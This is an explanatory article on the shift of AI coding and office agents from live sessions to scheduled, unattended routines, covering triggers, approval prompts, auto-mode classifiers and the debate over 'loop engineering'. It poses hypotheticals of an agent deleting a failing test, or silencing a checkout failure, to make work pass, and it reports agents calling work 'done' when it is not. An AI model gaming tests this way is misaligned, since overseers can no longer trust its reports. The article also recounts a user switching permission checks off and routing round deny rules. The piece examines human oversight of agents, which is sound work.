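# Routines and interactive sessions: how AI coding and work tools moved to scheduled, unattended runs

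## How a routine differs from an interactive session

AI coding and office tools use a language model to write code, edit documents, or sort and answer messages. People first used them live: a person typed a request, the AI answered, and the person corrected the answer before going further. Since 2025, and at a quickly growing rate in 2026, the same tools have also run from saved instructions that start at a set time or after some event, often with nobody at the keyboard. The machinery is nearly the same in both cases. They differ mostly in where the people are while the work happens, which is harder to determine than the product names suggest.

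A *model* is a trained system that takes in text and produces text, and a *prompt* is the text a person gives it. On its own, a model can only reply. A *tool* is a function that the surrounding program lets the model use, for instance to open a file, run a command or send an email. A model with tools is an *agent*. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes the work as a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks the result, and uses what it has learned to pick its next step. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the files involved, edit them and run the tests again.

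Programmers keep a project's files and the history of every change in a *repository*. A *pull request* is a proposed change to that repository, held for review before someone merges it. A *connector* links an agent to an outside service, such as email, chat or a ticket system, so the agent can read and write there. A *cron job* is a command that a computer runs at set times.

### Who starts, who is present, who can stop it, who checks

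In an *interactive session* (also called synchronous development), a person and an agent take turns, and the person can correct the agent while it works. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the command in progress, and a typed correction reaches the model as soon as its current tool calls finish.

A *delegated task* is a single job that a person hands over, leaves, and checks later. GitHub (2025) distinguishes this kind of work from its "agent mode", in which the developer watches the edits continuously inside the code editor. Its "coding agent" works in the cloud on an assigned issue, and the developer checks the work when reviewing the pull request. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in the background on a branch, a separate line of changes, for at most 59 minutes per session.

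A *routine* is a saved instruction that an agent carries out each time a *trigger* fires. The trigger can be a time, an event such as a new ticket, or a call from another program. A *run* is one execution, from trigger to finish. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* contrasts delegation, where a developer gives the agent a task each time, with automation, where the developer defines the task once and the trigger starts it from then on. A person therefore decides to start the work when writing the instruction, possibly months before a given run. "Routine" was also the product name in Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026); Anthropic now says "scheduled task", while GitHub and OpenAI say "automation".

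| | Interactive session | Delegated task | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | A person, message by message | A person, once per job | A trigger |
| Who is present? | The person who asked | Usually nobody, though the person may look in | Usually nobody |
| Who can stop an action before it takes effect? | The person, at any step | The person, if looking in; otherwise only limits set beforehand | Only limits set beforehand, unless the run pauses for an answer |
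| Who checks the result, and when? | The same person, throughout | The person who handed it over, at the end | Whoever reads the output, later, if anyone does |

The table gives typical answers, and product settings change the third row most. Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks that run on the user's own computer, and these can stall on an approval prompt (a request that the person allow an action before the agent takes it) until someone finds the session and answers. This lets a person decide whether to allow a risky step, but the work may sit idle all night. OpenAI's *Automations* takes the opposite default for its Codex agent. Where the organisation's policy allows it, runs proceed without approval prompts, and their findings go to an inbox to be read later.

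Anthropic's cloud runs normally start in *auto mode*, in which a second model allows or blocks most actions that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. A few kinds of action still wait. Anthropic specifies that the saved prompt is not live input from the user and cannot count as consent to anything the agent does during the run.

Human presence also varies: a delegated task can be watched almost as closely as a live session or left as unattended as a nightly run. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) sorts work with coding agents into six levels. At the level for a bounded, delegated task, the engineer stays nearby and can interrupt but is mostly uninvolved. At the top level, a trigger starts a manager agent, and people step in only for exceptions.

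Anthropic's *Loop engineering* classifies loops by what starts and stops them. A "turn-based" loop starts with each prompt; a "goal-based" loop also starts with a person but continues until it meets a stated condition or reaches a cap on turns; a "time-based" loop starts at intervals; and a "proactive" loop starts on an event or schedule "with no human in real time". This classification is useful for choosing a feature but incomplete for questions of oversight, because only the last type specifies whether a person is present, and someone may well be present during a time-based loop.

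### Asynchronous, scheduled and unattended

Much of the confusion about these tools comes from treating three properties as one: how long the work takes, where it runs, and whether the caller waits for the answer. Sarangmath (2026), in *What Is an Async Agent, Really?*, found dozens of posts that used the phrase "async agent" but little agreement among the few that defined it. The most common definition was an agent that runs for a while. His co-founder at Omnara, in a Hacker News thread, preferred the existing programming sense of "async", which depends only on whether the caller waits.

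Work is *asynchronous* when the person does not wait for it. It is *scheduled*, in a broad sense, when a clock time or an event starts the run instead of a person. It is *unattended* when nobody is watching who could correct or stop the AI before its actions take effect. A nightly routine usually has all three properties, which is probably why people confuse them, but each can occur without the other two.

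An engineer working asynchronously might run a refactoring job in one window and a bug fix in another. She starts both jobs herself, watches them, and steers when one drifts. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude Code gets automated ‘routines’ and a desktop makeover* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing this as the new shape of work for many developers.

A scheduled run can still have someone watching it. Suppose a run starts automatically at 9:07 a.m. and an engineer has it open in her browser. She can do nothing else until it finishes, so she reads along, ready to stop it. This arrangement is fragile because it depends on the run starting while she is there. Anthropic warns that a task scheduled for 9 a.m. on a user's own machine may start at 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day. By then, the engineer would have gone home.

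An exchange can be unattended even though a person started it and is waiting for the reply. One example is a customer asking a company's support bot for a refund while nobody at the company is watching.

### Hard cases

A session is interactive only while someone is attending to it. If a developer opens a live session, approves everything in advance and goes to lunch, the session stops being interactive when she leaves. From then on, the four questions have the same answers as for an unattended delegated task, although nothing on the screen has changed. Leaving a session to run unattended is also easier than it used to be. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands, so a session soon halts once the user has left. Current versions start terminal sessions in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background, so work can continue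 without blanket approval. When the developer returns, she can rewind the file edits, because Claude Code saves a snapshot before each one, but she cannot rewind a change to a remote database.

A repeating prompt in an open terminal is harder to classify. Claude Code's `/loop` command re-runs a prompt at an interval, such as every five minutes to check whether a pull request has new comments. Anthropic tied the command to the session, so it fires only between the user's turns and stops when the terminal closes, unless the user has moved the session to the background. A recurring task expires after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten one can run. Anthropic's comparison from April 2026 also described the loop as inheriting its approval prompts from the session. Judged by its trigger, the loop is a short-lived routine. It runs unattended only when the user steps away, which can happen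 several times in an afternoon.

A nightly run can be limited to writing drafts. One of Anthropic's launch examples starts at 2 a.m., takes the top bug from the team's issue tracker, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. The run is unattended, but the team's code does not change until a person merges the draft. On GitHub, the person who created an automation cannot approve the pull requests it opens, so any approval has to come from someone else. Limiting the run to drafts moves human control from the middle of the work to the end, which is often a good trade for code.

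Limiting a routine to drafts works only if the agent has no way to do anything else. Anthropic includes all of a user's connectors in a new scheduled task by default, and the agent can write through them as well as read. A prompt that asks for drafts doesn't prevent the agent from sending messages through a connector that allows it, but removing the connector does.

A customer-support bot can be considered interactive or unattended, depending on whether one takes the customer's position or the company's. Tines, a workflow automation vendor, classifies customer-support chat as "interactive" and has a separate mode for background runs started by a schedule or another system. That classification fits the customer's experience, since she asks questions, gets answers, and can object to them. For the company, though, an incoming message has triggered a saved instruction, and no employee has seen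 the reply before it is sent. The customer can say that an answer doesn't help her, but she can't tell if it misstates the refund policy, and she may not want to stop a refund that is too large. A run should therefore count as attended only if someone present has the knowledge and authority to correct the work. By that standard, the bot is unattended even while a customer is talking to it.

### Why a routine is more than a cron job

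Computers have long run work on a timer. The Open Group's *crontab*, a page of the Unix standard, defines an entry as a list of commands and the times to run them. A cron job might copy a database every night at 3 a.m. Its script can contain branches, such as sending a warning if the disk is full, but a programmer wrote every branch in advance.

A routine's saved text sets a goal and perhaps some rules, and the model chooses the steps anew at each run. If the goal is to attempt a fix for the top bug, the agent opens different files and runs different commands on Tuesday than on Monday because the bug is different, and it may take different steps even if it gets the same bug twice. A colleague can work out what a cron script will do by reading it, but a routine's prompt shows them only what its writer wanted. Because the model chooses the steps, a routine can handle a bug report that no programmer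 foresaw, but a few successful trials are weaker evidence about how the next run will go than they would be for a script.

SiliconANGLE contrasts routines with cron in much the same way, differing mainly in terminology. It reserves "agent" for continuous processes that keep their state, so it calls routines something like dynamic cron jobs or short-lived agents.

Routines can also be combined with cron and ordinary scripts. In an example workflow from GitHub, a cron schedule starts a Copilot agent every day at 11:55 p.m. UTC, gives it a prompt, and sets an option that prevents it from asking the user questions. Cron is only the trigger, and what follows is a routine. Anthropic advises users to put the fixed parts of a loop into scripts that the agent runs, because that costs less than having a model reason through the same steps every time. A well-built routine may therefore be mostly script,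 with the model making the few choices that a script cannot.

### The same prompt at 2 p.m. and at 2 a.m.

Suppose an agent runs twice with the same model, prompt, tools and repository, once at 2 p.m. while an engineer watches and once at 2 a.m. with nobody watching. Its task is to get a failing payment test to pass and then release the change. Partway through, the agent concludes that the test is out of date and deletes it.

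The model is the same in both runs. Anthropic describes the underlying loop as identical across all of Claude Code's interfaces, and the agent has the same chance, *p*, of making this mistake in the afternoon or at night. Let *c* be the chance that the engineer notices and stops the agent in time. The faulty change goes out with probability *p*(1 − *c*) in the afternoon and *p* at night, when no one is there to stop it. With invented figures of 4% for *p* and 75% for *c*, that happens in 1% of afternoon runs and 4% of night runs. A benchmark of the model alone can help estimate *p* but not *c*.

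How much risk this adds depends on how carefully the person was watching. Osmani says supervised work typically fails through approval fatigue, where after enough prompts every approval feels the same, whatever it permits. An engineer who approves prompts without checking them has a *c* near zero, so her afternoon session is hardly safer than the night run.

A rough request is enough in a live session because the person can refine it in the next message, but Anthropic tells users that the prompt for a scheduled task must be self-contained and explicit about what success looks like. For example, if an engineer's prompt doesn't say whether the agent may delete a test, an agent running at 2 a.m. has to guess or stop and wait until morning, whereas in a live session it could ask her.

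## From code completion to scheduled agents, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, an engineer could not leave a coding assistant to repair a test overnight, because assistants acted only in response to typing. By 2026, she could write the instruction once and leave the assistant to carry it out unattended. The change came in steps, and at each one engineers handed over some of the work they had been doing themselves. The steps were less orderly than the product launches suggest, and scheduling in particular is older than most of the products now known for it.

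### From accepting a line to supervising an agent

GitHub released Copilot as a technical preview in June 2021. It sent the code around the cursor to a model from OpenAI and showed the model's continuation in grey, anything from the rest of a line to a whole function. The programmer pressed Tab to accept it or kept typing. Models had become good enough at continuing real code that the suggestions were worth reading. Copilot couldn't run anything, though, so the programmer had to test each suggestion.

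OpenAI's ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI had trained its model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so people could describe a change in ordinary words and then say what was wrong with the answer. Programmers copied code out of the browser, ran it, pasted the error message back and waited for another attempt. The model suggested what to try next, but the programmer had to run the code, a step that agents now carry out with tools.

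In February 2025 GitHub introduced Copilot's agent mode and Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. The model could now run tests and read the errors itself, while the user followed along, approved commands and interrupted when the work went off course. Some users soon stopped approving each command. By July 2025 Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, was running Claude Code with its permission checks off, which he called yolo mode. Ronacher (2025) found that rules denying a command had no effect in that mode, so he placed dummy programs where the agent would look for the real ones. Each dummy printed a reminder to use the right tool and then failed.

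### Handing the job over

In May 2025 OpenAI launched Codex as a cloud agent, GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent, and Google opened its agent Jules to the public. The Cursor code editor gained background agents at about the same time. A developer could delegate a task to any of these agents and usually got back a pull request. This worked partly because models had improved and partly because each job ran on its own temporary machine. The machine had a copy of the repository and the software needed to run it, and a bad command there could not damage the developer's own computer. Anthropic followed on 20 October 2025 with Claude Code on the web.

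An agent on a laptop stops when the lid closes. Once agents ran on temporary machines of their own, a company needed to add little more than a timer to start them at night.

Users were also starting to approve whole jobs instead of single actions. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), on 24 November 2025 the company's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, gained a setting that lets the user approve a plan once and have the agent carry it out within the approved boundaries without asking again. The same release let users schedule recurring browser tasks, more than three months before Claude Code had a scheduling command.

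### Schedules older than the agents

OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT in January 2025, four months before it released its cloud coding agent. A subscriber could ask for a news briefing every morning, and ChatGPT would write it at the set time and send a notification, whether or not the subscriber was online. Google added scheduled actions to its Gemini app in June 2025. These runs were already asynchronous, scheduled and unattended, so the period doesn't divide into neat stages with scheduling last. They carried little risk because the typical result was a message to the person who had asked for it, and a poor briefing wasted only a minute of that person's time. The products of 2026 connected the same kind of timer to agents that could change a repository or write through a user's accounts.

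Programmers had also been building routines by hand. Claude Code's "print mode" lets a script send a prompt and get the result back without a live session, and cron can run that script on a schedule. When Anthropic launched routines, it said developers were already automating their work with Claude Code but managing the cron jobs, servers and connections to other tools themselves. Much of what arrived in 2026 therefore packaged what developers had already been doing, but it also let people who had never edited a cron table set up a routine by typing `/schedule daily PR review at 9am` and answering a few questions.

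### Anthropic's releases in 2026

Anthropic's releases are the best documented, and they show how a run gradually stopped depending on the user's own machine.

| Date in 2026 | Release | What starts a run | What the user must keep on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Scheduled tasks in Cowork | A schedule, or the user on demand | The computer |
| 7 March | `/loop` in Claude Code | An interval | The Claude Code session |
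| By 23 March | Desktop schedules | A schedule | The computer and the desktop app |
| By 23 March | Cloud schedules | A schedule | Nothing |
| 14 April | Routines | A schedule, a call from another program, or a GitHub event | Nothing |
| 9 June | Scheduled runs for Claude Managed Agents | A cron schedule | Nothing |
| 7 July | Cowork tasks in the cloud | A schedule, or the user on demand | Nothing, unless the task needs a local folder |

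Anthropic's changelog lists `/loop` under 7 March, with the example of running "check the deploy" every five minutes (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks* reports that recurring tasks deleted themselves after three days at launch; Anthropic has since extended that to seven. The article also gives a more ambitious example from Thariq Shihipar, a developer at Anthropic, in which Claude Code checks error logs every few hours and opens pull requests for the bugs it can fix. On 10 March, Anthropic added a setting that stops all scheduled jobs mid-session.

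By 23 March, the documentation covered cloud and desktop schedules. *Claude Code Digest* (pricci1, 2026) logged the changes that day and described Claude as turning from an on-demand assistant into a "persistent daemon", a process that stays running in the background. In the same week, Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview, which complements scheduling because a scheduled run can stall on an approval prompt.

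When routines launched on 14 April, the cloud schedules that people had already made with `/schedule` became routines. Events could now start runs too. A monitoring system could start a run when errors passed a threshold, and a merged change in a Python library could start one that made the matching change in the Go version. Anthropic limited routines to 5 runs a day on its Pro plan, 15 on Max and 25 on Team and Enterprise, and charged extra for further runs. A support desk that receives 200 tickets a day would have had to pay extra to give each ticket its own run. Anthropic's current documentation describes an hourly limit on scheduled runs.

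On 8 April, Anthropic introduced Claude Managed Agents, a separate product for companies that build their own agents and want Anthropic to host them. It announced scheduled runs on 9 June, according to AI Radar's copy of the post, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The post says that the retailer Rakuten uses agents to turn spreadsheets into weekly or monthly reports, and that Actively AI, a sales-software company, replaced scheduling infrastructure it had built itself. At Ando, agents watch hiring and sales channels for proposed next steps, follow up when these fall due and send meeting reminders. Ando's agents therefore write to people who did not start the run and may not know about the schedule. Anthropic selected these customers and does not give the number of runs or the failure rate for any of them.

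Cowork, which applies the same kind of agent to office work, began on 12 January as a preview that ran on the user's own computer. On 7 July, Anthropic began moving Cowork sessions to the cloud, starting with the Max plan, which let scheduled tasks run "with no device online". According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, tasks that people had created on their computers move to the cloud automatically on individual paid plans, and on company plans where an administrator has allowed it. A report set up in March that had run only when its owner's laptop was open could now run while she was on holiday.

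On the same day, Anthropic gave its Microsoft 365 connector write access. Claude could previously only search and read, but once a company's administrators turned this on, it could also send email and change calendar entries. Combined with the other change that day, this meant that an office worker with no programming skills could have an agent send email on a schedule while all her devices were off.

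In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with ordinary chat, and users with the merged version can now schedule a task from any conversation. On 21 October it opened a preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as "a proactive agent".

A vendor's page is good evidence of a launch date but weaker evidence of what the vendor said that day. Anthropic's post of 14 April, for instance, refers readers to Managed Agents' scheduled runs, which did not exist until June, so someone has edited it since.

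### A name that came back

Anthropic used "routine" as a product name only briefly. According to dsebastien's *Claude Code Routines*, Anthropic first called the cloud feature "web scheduled tasks" and folded it into routines in April. A 2 June copy of Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* still used the new name throughout. By 30 October the changelog mentioned a "Scheduled tasks page", so Anthropic had returned to something close to the original name between those dates.

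Scheduled tasks were previously called routines, and the old name still appears in several places. The page for managing them has "routines" in its address, the `/routines` command still works, and one switch for administrators is labeled "Scheduled tasks (Was Routines)". The current name is a little misleading because, as Anthropic explains, a scheduled task doesn't need a schedule. A task that starts only on GitHub events has no next run time.

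The feature's behaviour has changed along with its name, so older guides may be out of date on both. In June Anthropic told users that a routine had no approval prompts during a run, but it now describes cases in which a run stops and waits for a person.

### The same idea at other companies

OpenAI's Codex desktop app came out in February 2026, slightly before `/loop`, with an Automations tab where the user picks a project, a prompt, a schedule, and whether the agent works on the user's own copy of the files or a separate one. The app archives runs that find nothing instead of adding them to the user's inbox. Addy Osmani, the software engineer whose levels of autonomy came up earlier, reports that OpenAI uses these automations internally for what Osmani calls "boring stuff": sorting the day's issues, summarising failed builds, and looking for bugs introduced the week before.

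Google added scheduled tasks to Jules in late 2025. In March 2026, Cursor launched automations that start on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a Slack message or a merged pull request. GitHub offers automations for Copilot, and in autumn 2026 automations reached VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Most of these releases came within about a year of each other, most likely because the companies all had agents that could finish a small job alone and cloud machines to run them. By June, Osmani had compared the parts of the Codex app and Claude Code in a table and concluded that the choice of tool no longer made much difference.

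### The argument about loops

The vendors had shipped most of this before programmers had a name for working with it. The name "loop engineering" caught on in June 2026, after two short statements early that month. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said, "I don't prompt Claude anymore." He said that his loops prompted Claude and worked out what to do, and that "My job is to write loops." Peter Steinberger, the developer of the OpenClaw agent, posted that programmers should be designing loops to prompt their agents. According to Magnet, three million people read his post within a week.

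Both men build agent software and gain if others work the way they do. Their statements are self-reports, not usage data. In his statement, Cherny doesn't indicate how many loops he runs, how much of their output he discards, or what the same habit would cost an outside customer. His account does show that one very well-placed engineer finds the practice workable, but only usage records can show how common it is.

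Osmani's essay *Loop Engineering*, which shares its title with Anthropic's guide, appeared on 7 June and is the fullest sympathetic account. He defines the practice as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. His loop has five components: automations that find work on a schedule, separate working copies so that agents don't overwrite each other's files, written project knowledge, connectors, and additional agents that check the first one's work. It also needs a record outside the conversation, such as a text file, because the model retains nothing between runs.

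One of Osmani's loops is a routine that starts every morning. An agent reads yesterday's failed builds, the open issues and the recent changes, and writes down what it finds. For each finding worth pursuing, a second agent drafts a fix in its own working copy and a third reviews the draft against the project's tests and conventions. The loop then opens a pull request and updates the ticket. Whatever it can't handle goes to Osmani's inbox, and the next morning's run reads the file of notes to see what has already been tried.

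Osmani still calls himself sceptical, and his first reservation is the cost. Each additional agent does its own reading and reasoning, and advice from people with an unlimited budget for tokens, the units of text that vendors charge for, may not suit anyone else. Magnet's author ran up a triple-digit bill with the second draft of a loop, on a problem that would have taken twenty minutes to solve by hand, but still thinks Steinberger is right.

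His other reservations concern quality. Nobody is watching when an unattended loop makes a mistake, and even if a second agent checks the work, a task marked "done" may not be. The faster a loop produces code, the further its owner falls behind in understanding it. He expects two people to build identical loops and get opposite results, because one uses the loop to speed up work she already understands and the other uses it to avoid understanding the work. If he is right, an expert's success is poor evidence of how well the same loop would work for a beginner.

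Ronacher had tried something simpler a year earlier and mostly given it up. His post of 30 July 2025 lists saved prompts he wrote for Claude Code and then stopped using. Separate prompts told the agent to fetch bug reports from GitHub and fix them, write commit messages, add tests at the end of a job, and take the next item from a to-do list. He also had high hopes for print mode, because it allows a script to run mostly fixed code and use the model for a little judgement, but he found it slow, hard to debug and not reliable enough. About 95% of his workflow consisted of talking to the agent and giving it more context.

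A schedule would have solved only some of Ronacher's complaints. He forgot that some commands existed and never got into the habit of using others, and a trigger removes the need to remember them. But he also found that the bug-fixing prompt did no better than pasting in the link to the issue and saying aloud how he thought the fix should go, and nobody is there to give that guidance during a run at 2 a.m. He also noticed that automation made it easier for him to stop thinking, and that he came to overestimate the agent over time. His rule was to do the job by hand a few times first, then have the agent do it three times and ask whether he would accept each result. That still looks sensible for anyone about to schedule a prompt.

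Armin Ronacher returned to the subject on 23 June 2026 in his blog essay *The Coming Loop*, which opens with a quote from Cherny.

Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, uses "loop" more narrowly than Osmani, focusing on who decides that the work is finished rather than who finds it. A coding agent's own loop of acting and checking ends when the model marks the work as finished. In the outer loop Ronacher describes, the surrounding program (the "harness") determines whether the work really is finished and, if not, sends the agent back with another message or a fresh session. "Done" then becomes a signal from one machine to another, and Ronacher isn't sure what is left for him to do.

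He reports good results from loops in some areas. He used one to port MiniJinja, a template engine, to Go, and he thinks they also suit performance experiments, security scanning and research. He thinks loops work in these cases because the agent either translates existing code or produces something nobody means to keep. He has had little success with code that has to last. He finds that models respond to a local failure with a local defence, such as a fallback for malformed data, where a good engineer would make the malformed data impossible to write. A loop adds more of these defences at every pass, so the program looks sturdier but becomes harder to understand. He judges the code from hands-off sessions to be worse than what he was getting the previous autumn, when people stepped in more often. He notes that this is his own taste, and he gives no measurements.

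Ronacher expects loops to win anyway, for two reasons. The first is security. Attackers and researchers will run agents against everybody's software, and maintainers will need agents to cope with the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, already face a flood of reports that are now mostly AI-generated. This supports using loops to sort and reproduce bug reports, but Ronacher concedes that defenders may not need them to write patches. The second reason is competition from companies he imagines, in which five people do the work of fifty. That would push loops into lasting code as well, but he names no such company.

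Other sceptics objected to agents shipping code without human approval. Rezha Julio read Ronacher's essay with discomfort and responded with *I Refuse to Let the Loop Ship My Code*, in which he insists on reviewing the agent's output before it ships. Osmani would probably agree, since he also tells engineers to ship only code they have confirmed works. If so, the disagreement is about the volume of code and whether a human reviewer can keep up.

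An anonymous commenter on Hacker News described two camps at work, one that runs loops and doesn't understand the resulting code, and another that is "inundated" with pull requests and exhausted from trying to maintain quality. Ronacher had encountered the same problem outside a company. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted on 24 May, he complained that AI-written bug reports about Pi, an agent harness he is involved with, were confidently worded but usually wrong about the cause. He asked people to send only the command they ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error. These accounts are anecdotes, and no better as data than Cherny's, but they suggest that people who run loops may never see the work they create for those who have to read the output.

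## What happens when a routine runs

Every run of a routine goes through much the same steps, whatever starts it. Alert triage, one of the uses Anthropic suggests for its cloud scheduled tasks, includes them all. A monitoring tool detects that a program is producing too many errors and starts a run. The agent looks for the cause in the code and opens a draft pull request with a proposed fix, which the engineer on call can review instead of starting from scratch.

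Suppose the program is an online shop's checkout, and the errors begin at 2:10 a.m. while the engineer is asleep.

### From the alert to the agent

The monitoring tool starts the run by sending a web request to the routine's own address. The request carries a token, a secret string that lets the caller start this routine and do nothing else. It can also carry up to 65,536 characters of text about the case. The sample request in Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API* contains the words "Stack trace attached" and an alert number from Sentry, a service that collects program errors. A stack trace lists the function calls in progress when the program failed, and an engineer needs it to find the fault. But the sample has no attachment. The text is the only field that reaches the agent, and it doesn't include the trace.

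In a live session, the engineer would paste in the trace, either upfront or when the agent asked for it. For an unattended run, whoever sets up the monitoring tool has to include the trace in the text or give the agent a way to fetch it.

Anthropic's server creates a session and returns a link to it without waiting for the work to finish. It doesn't check whether it has already received the same request. If the monitoring tool gets no response and tries again, two sessions may start, and in the morning the engineer may find two pull requests for the same error.

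Each session runs on a new virtual machine, a simulated computer with about 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. The run starts with a fresh clone (copy) of the repository from GitHub. Unless the prompt specifies otherwise, the agent starts from the default branch, where a team normally collects its finished changes.

The agent therefore has the team's current code, but not necessarily the code that customers are using. The engineer would know the shop is still on Thursday's release. An agent that matches the trace against recent commits could blame a change that nobody has deployed yet. In the version of the example in Anthropic's launch post, the agent compares the trace with recent deployments, which is closer to what an engineer would do. To do that, it needs access to a record of deployments.

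### The environment and the assignment

A saved configuration, called the *environment*, sets the machine's level of internet access, supplies values such as the address of a test database, and can include a setup script that installs tools. If the script finishes within about five minutes, Anthropic saves a snapshot of the disk and starts later sessions from it, rebuilding the snapshot after roughly a week. Software that the agent installs during a run doesn't carry over to the next one.

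Small gaps here can stop a run that would have worked on the engineer's laptop. A settings file she never committed to the repository is missing from the clone. The PostgreSQL database is installed but not running, so the agent has to start it before any test that needs it. The default list of permitted internet hosts includes the monitoring service Datadog but not Sentry. The engineer could open the sample alert in her browser, but the agent would need a Sentry connector or a change to the network settings to fetch the trace.

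Claude then receives the saved prompt as its assignment. The alert text arrives separately, in a block labelled as untrusted data, and Claude treats it as background unless the saved prompt says to act on it. An alert-triage prompt therefore has to mention the alert explicitly. In June, Anthropic said only that the text was passed to the routine alongside its prompt. If a routine written then has a prompt that never mentions the alert, it may now start on time but not investigate the alert.

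Once it has the assignment, the agent works as it would in any session. The engineer could save it time by mentioning that the full test suite takes an hour and the checkout tests take two minutes. Otherwise, the agent may start the full suite. Claude Code waits at most ten minutes for a command in the foreground, then moves it to the background and by default stops it after another thirty minutes, so an hour-long suite wouldn't finish.

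### The draft and the stored session

When the agent has a fix, it pushes the change to a new branch whose name starts with `claude/`, unless the prompt specifies another branch. It then opens the draft pull request with a link back to the alert. If the routine includes a chat connector, the agent can also post a message to the on-call channel. In a live session, the engineer would have watched the agent make the change and might have objected to the first edit. In a routine, she first sees the change as a finished proposal, with a description written by the same agent.

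She can check the description against the transcript, because the run stays in the routine's history as a full session. A status of "Succeeded" there means only that the session ended without a reported failure. By default, the pull request and each of Claude's commits also link to the session. Several hours after the run, she can continue it as an interactive session, asking why the agent blamed that commit or telling it to try another approach.

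The machine pauses after a few minutes without activity, with its files saved. Anthropic may later reclaim it and supply a new one when she reopens the session, so any work the agent hasn't pushed to GitHub is less safe.

### Why the prompt must include the test of success

In a live session, the prompt only has to get the work started. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud*, Claude pushes its branch when it reaches "a stopping point", and the user can then comment on individual lines and send it back to work. In an unattended run, nobody is there to reject the result, so the prompt has to include the standard that the engineer would otherwise have applied to the first attempt.

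How detailed a prompt must be depends on what the run produces. Anthropic's launch post includes a one-sentence prompt for having the agent find the service responsible for an alert and post a summary with a proposed first step. That is probably enough for a message, since the engineer can spot a bad summary in a minute. "Fix the error in the alert" is also one sentence, but it leaves much more for the agent to decide. If the alert came from a checkout failure, the agent could make the code ignore the failure, which would stop the alerts while customers still couldn't pay.

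A fuller prompt might include instructions to write a test that fails because of the reported error, change the code until that test passes, leave the existing tests unchanged, and link the draft to the alert. It should also cover the case where the agent can't reproduce the error, for instance by having it write a short note on what it tried instead of opening a pull request. If the prompt mentions only a fix, the agent may well produce one based on a guess.

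The engineer can find many of the gaps before relying on the routine. A "Run now" button starts a run immediately and accepts the same kind of text the monitoring tool would send, so she can replay last week's alert. If she wants to explain something to the agent while watching the run, that explanation belongs in the prompt.

A run scheduled on the user's own computer can start hours late, so Anthropic suggests building a time check into the prompt. The prompt for a morning code review might limit it to that day's commits and, if the run starts after 5 p.m., have it skip the review and post a summary of what it missed. An engineer who asks for a review at 11 p.m. already knows it is too late for the morning meeting, so the request doesn't need a time check.

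### How can a run know what the previous one did?

By default, each run starts in a new session and, in the cloud, on a new machine. This protects it from some of the previous run's mistakes, such as a half-finished edit or a wrong theory about a bug, but it also loses any useful information from the previous run.

The nightly routine that drafts a fix for the top bug in the issue tracker can produce duplicates. If nobody has dealt with the draft by the following night, the same bug may still be at the top. The next run starts without the previous run's context, so it picks the same bug and opens a second draft. After a week's holiday, the team could return to seven drafts for one bug.

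Several of Anthropic's example routines need more continuity between runs than a fresh session provides. One labels issues opened "since the last run", and another checks the documentation against changes merged since then. The agent has to use something outside its own session to work out when the last run was.

The work itself is often the most reliable source for what still needs doing. An issue that already has a label doesn't need sorting, so a prompt can ask for every unlabelled issue instead of every recent one. This also lets a routine catch up after missed runs. If a routine's connection to GitHub expires, it skips its runs, and it resumes on its own if the user reconnects within 72 hours. If the connection fails on Friday evening and someone restores it on Monday morning, a prompt that asks for unlabelled issues will find them all, while one limited to the past 24 hours will miss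 Saturday's.

The same approach works for alert triage. The prompt can instruct the agent to check open pull requests first and stop if one already links to the alert. This prevents most duplicates, but two runs that start within seconds of each other can still create them, because neither has opened a pull request when the other checks.

A file of notes can record what the finished work doesn't show, such as a fix that the agent tried and abandoned. Osmani's morning loop uses one. In the cloud, the agent normally writes to a `claude/` branch, but the next run starts from the default branch. The agent won't find the notes on that run unless someone has merged them or the prompt gives their location. Keeping the notes in an outside document, which the agent reaches through a connector, avoids this problem.

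A person can ask Claude Code why last night's run did nothing, and Claude will read that run's log to explain. This uses the `/schedule` command, which doesn't work inside a cloud session, so a routine can't use it to read its own history. In a *project*, however, which is Anthropic's feature for coordinating several cloud sessions, a run can continue an existing thread instead of starting a new one.

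Anthropic's descriptions of GitHub triggers conflict on whether updates to the same pull request share a session. According to the launch post, Claude opens one session for each pull request and feeds later comments and test failures into it. According to the documentation from June onward, two updates to a pull request start two independent sessions. If the documentation is right, a routine that reviews code may repeat its earlier comments on a pull request unless it reads them first.

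### An open session, a computer or the cloud

Memory also depends on where the schedule is kept. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* compares three places: an open Claude Code session, where the user sets a repeating prompt with `/loop`; the desktop app on the user's computer; and Anthropic's cloud.

| | Open session | Own computer | Anthropic's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be on? | The computer and the session | The computer, awake, with the app open | Nothing belonging to the user |
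| Which files can the agent reach? | Local files | Local files, including uncommitted changes | A fresh clone of the repository |
| What does a run remember? | The conversation so far | Nothing, but local files remain | Nothing, unless it continues a project thread |
| What is the shortest interval? | One minute | One minute | One hour |
| What happens to a missed run? | It runs once when a busy session becomes free; a closed session never makes up its missed runs | The app makes up only the latest missed run from the past seven days | The routine skips runs while GitHub is disconnected, then resumes |

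An open session suits short monitoring tasks, such as watching a deployment for the next hour while the user does something else. Each repetition continues the same conversation, so the agent can refer to what it found five minutes earlier. If the user closes the terminal and resumes the session the next day, Anthropic's tool restores an unexpired task that runs at a fixed interval, but not one whose intervals Claude was choosing.

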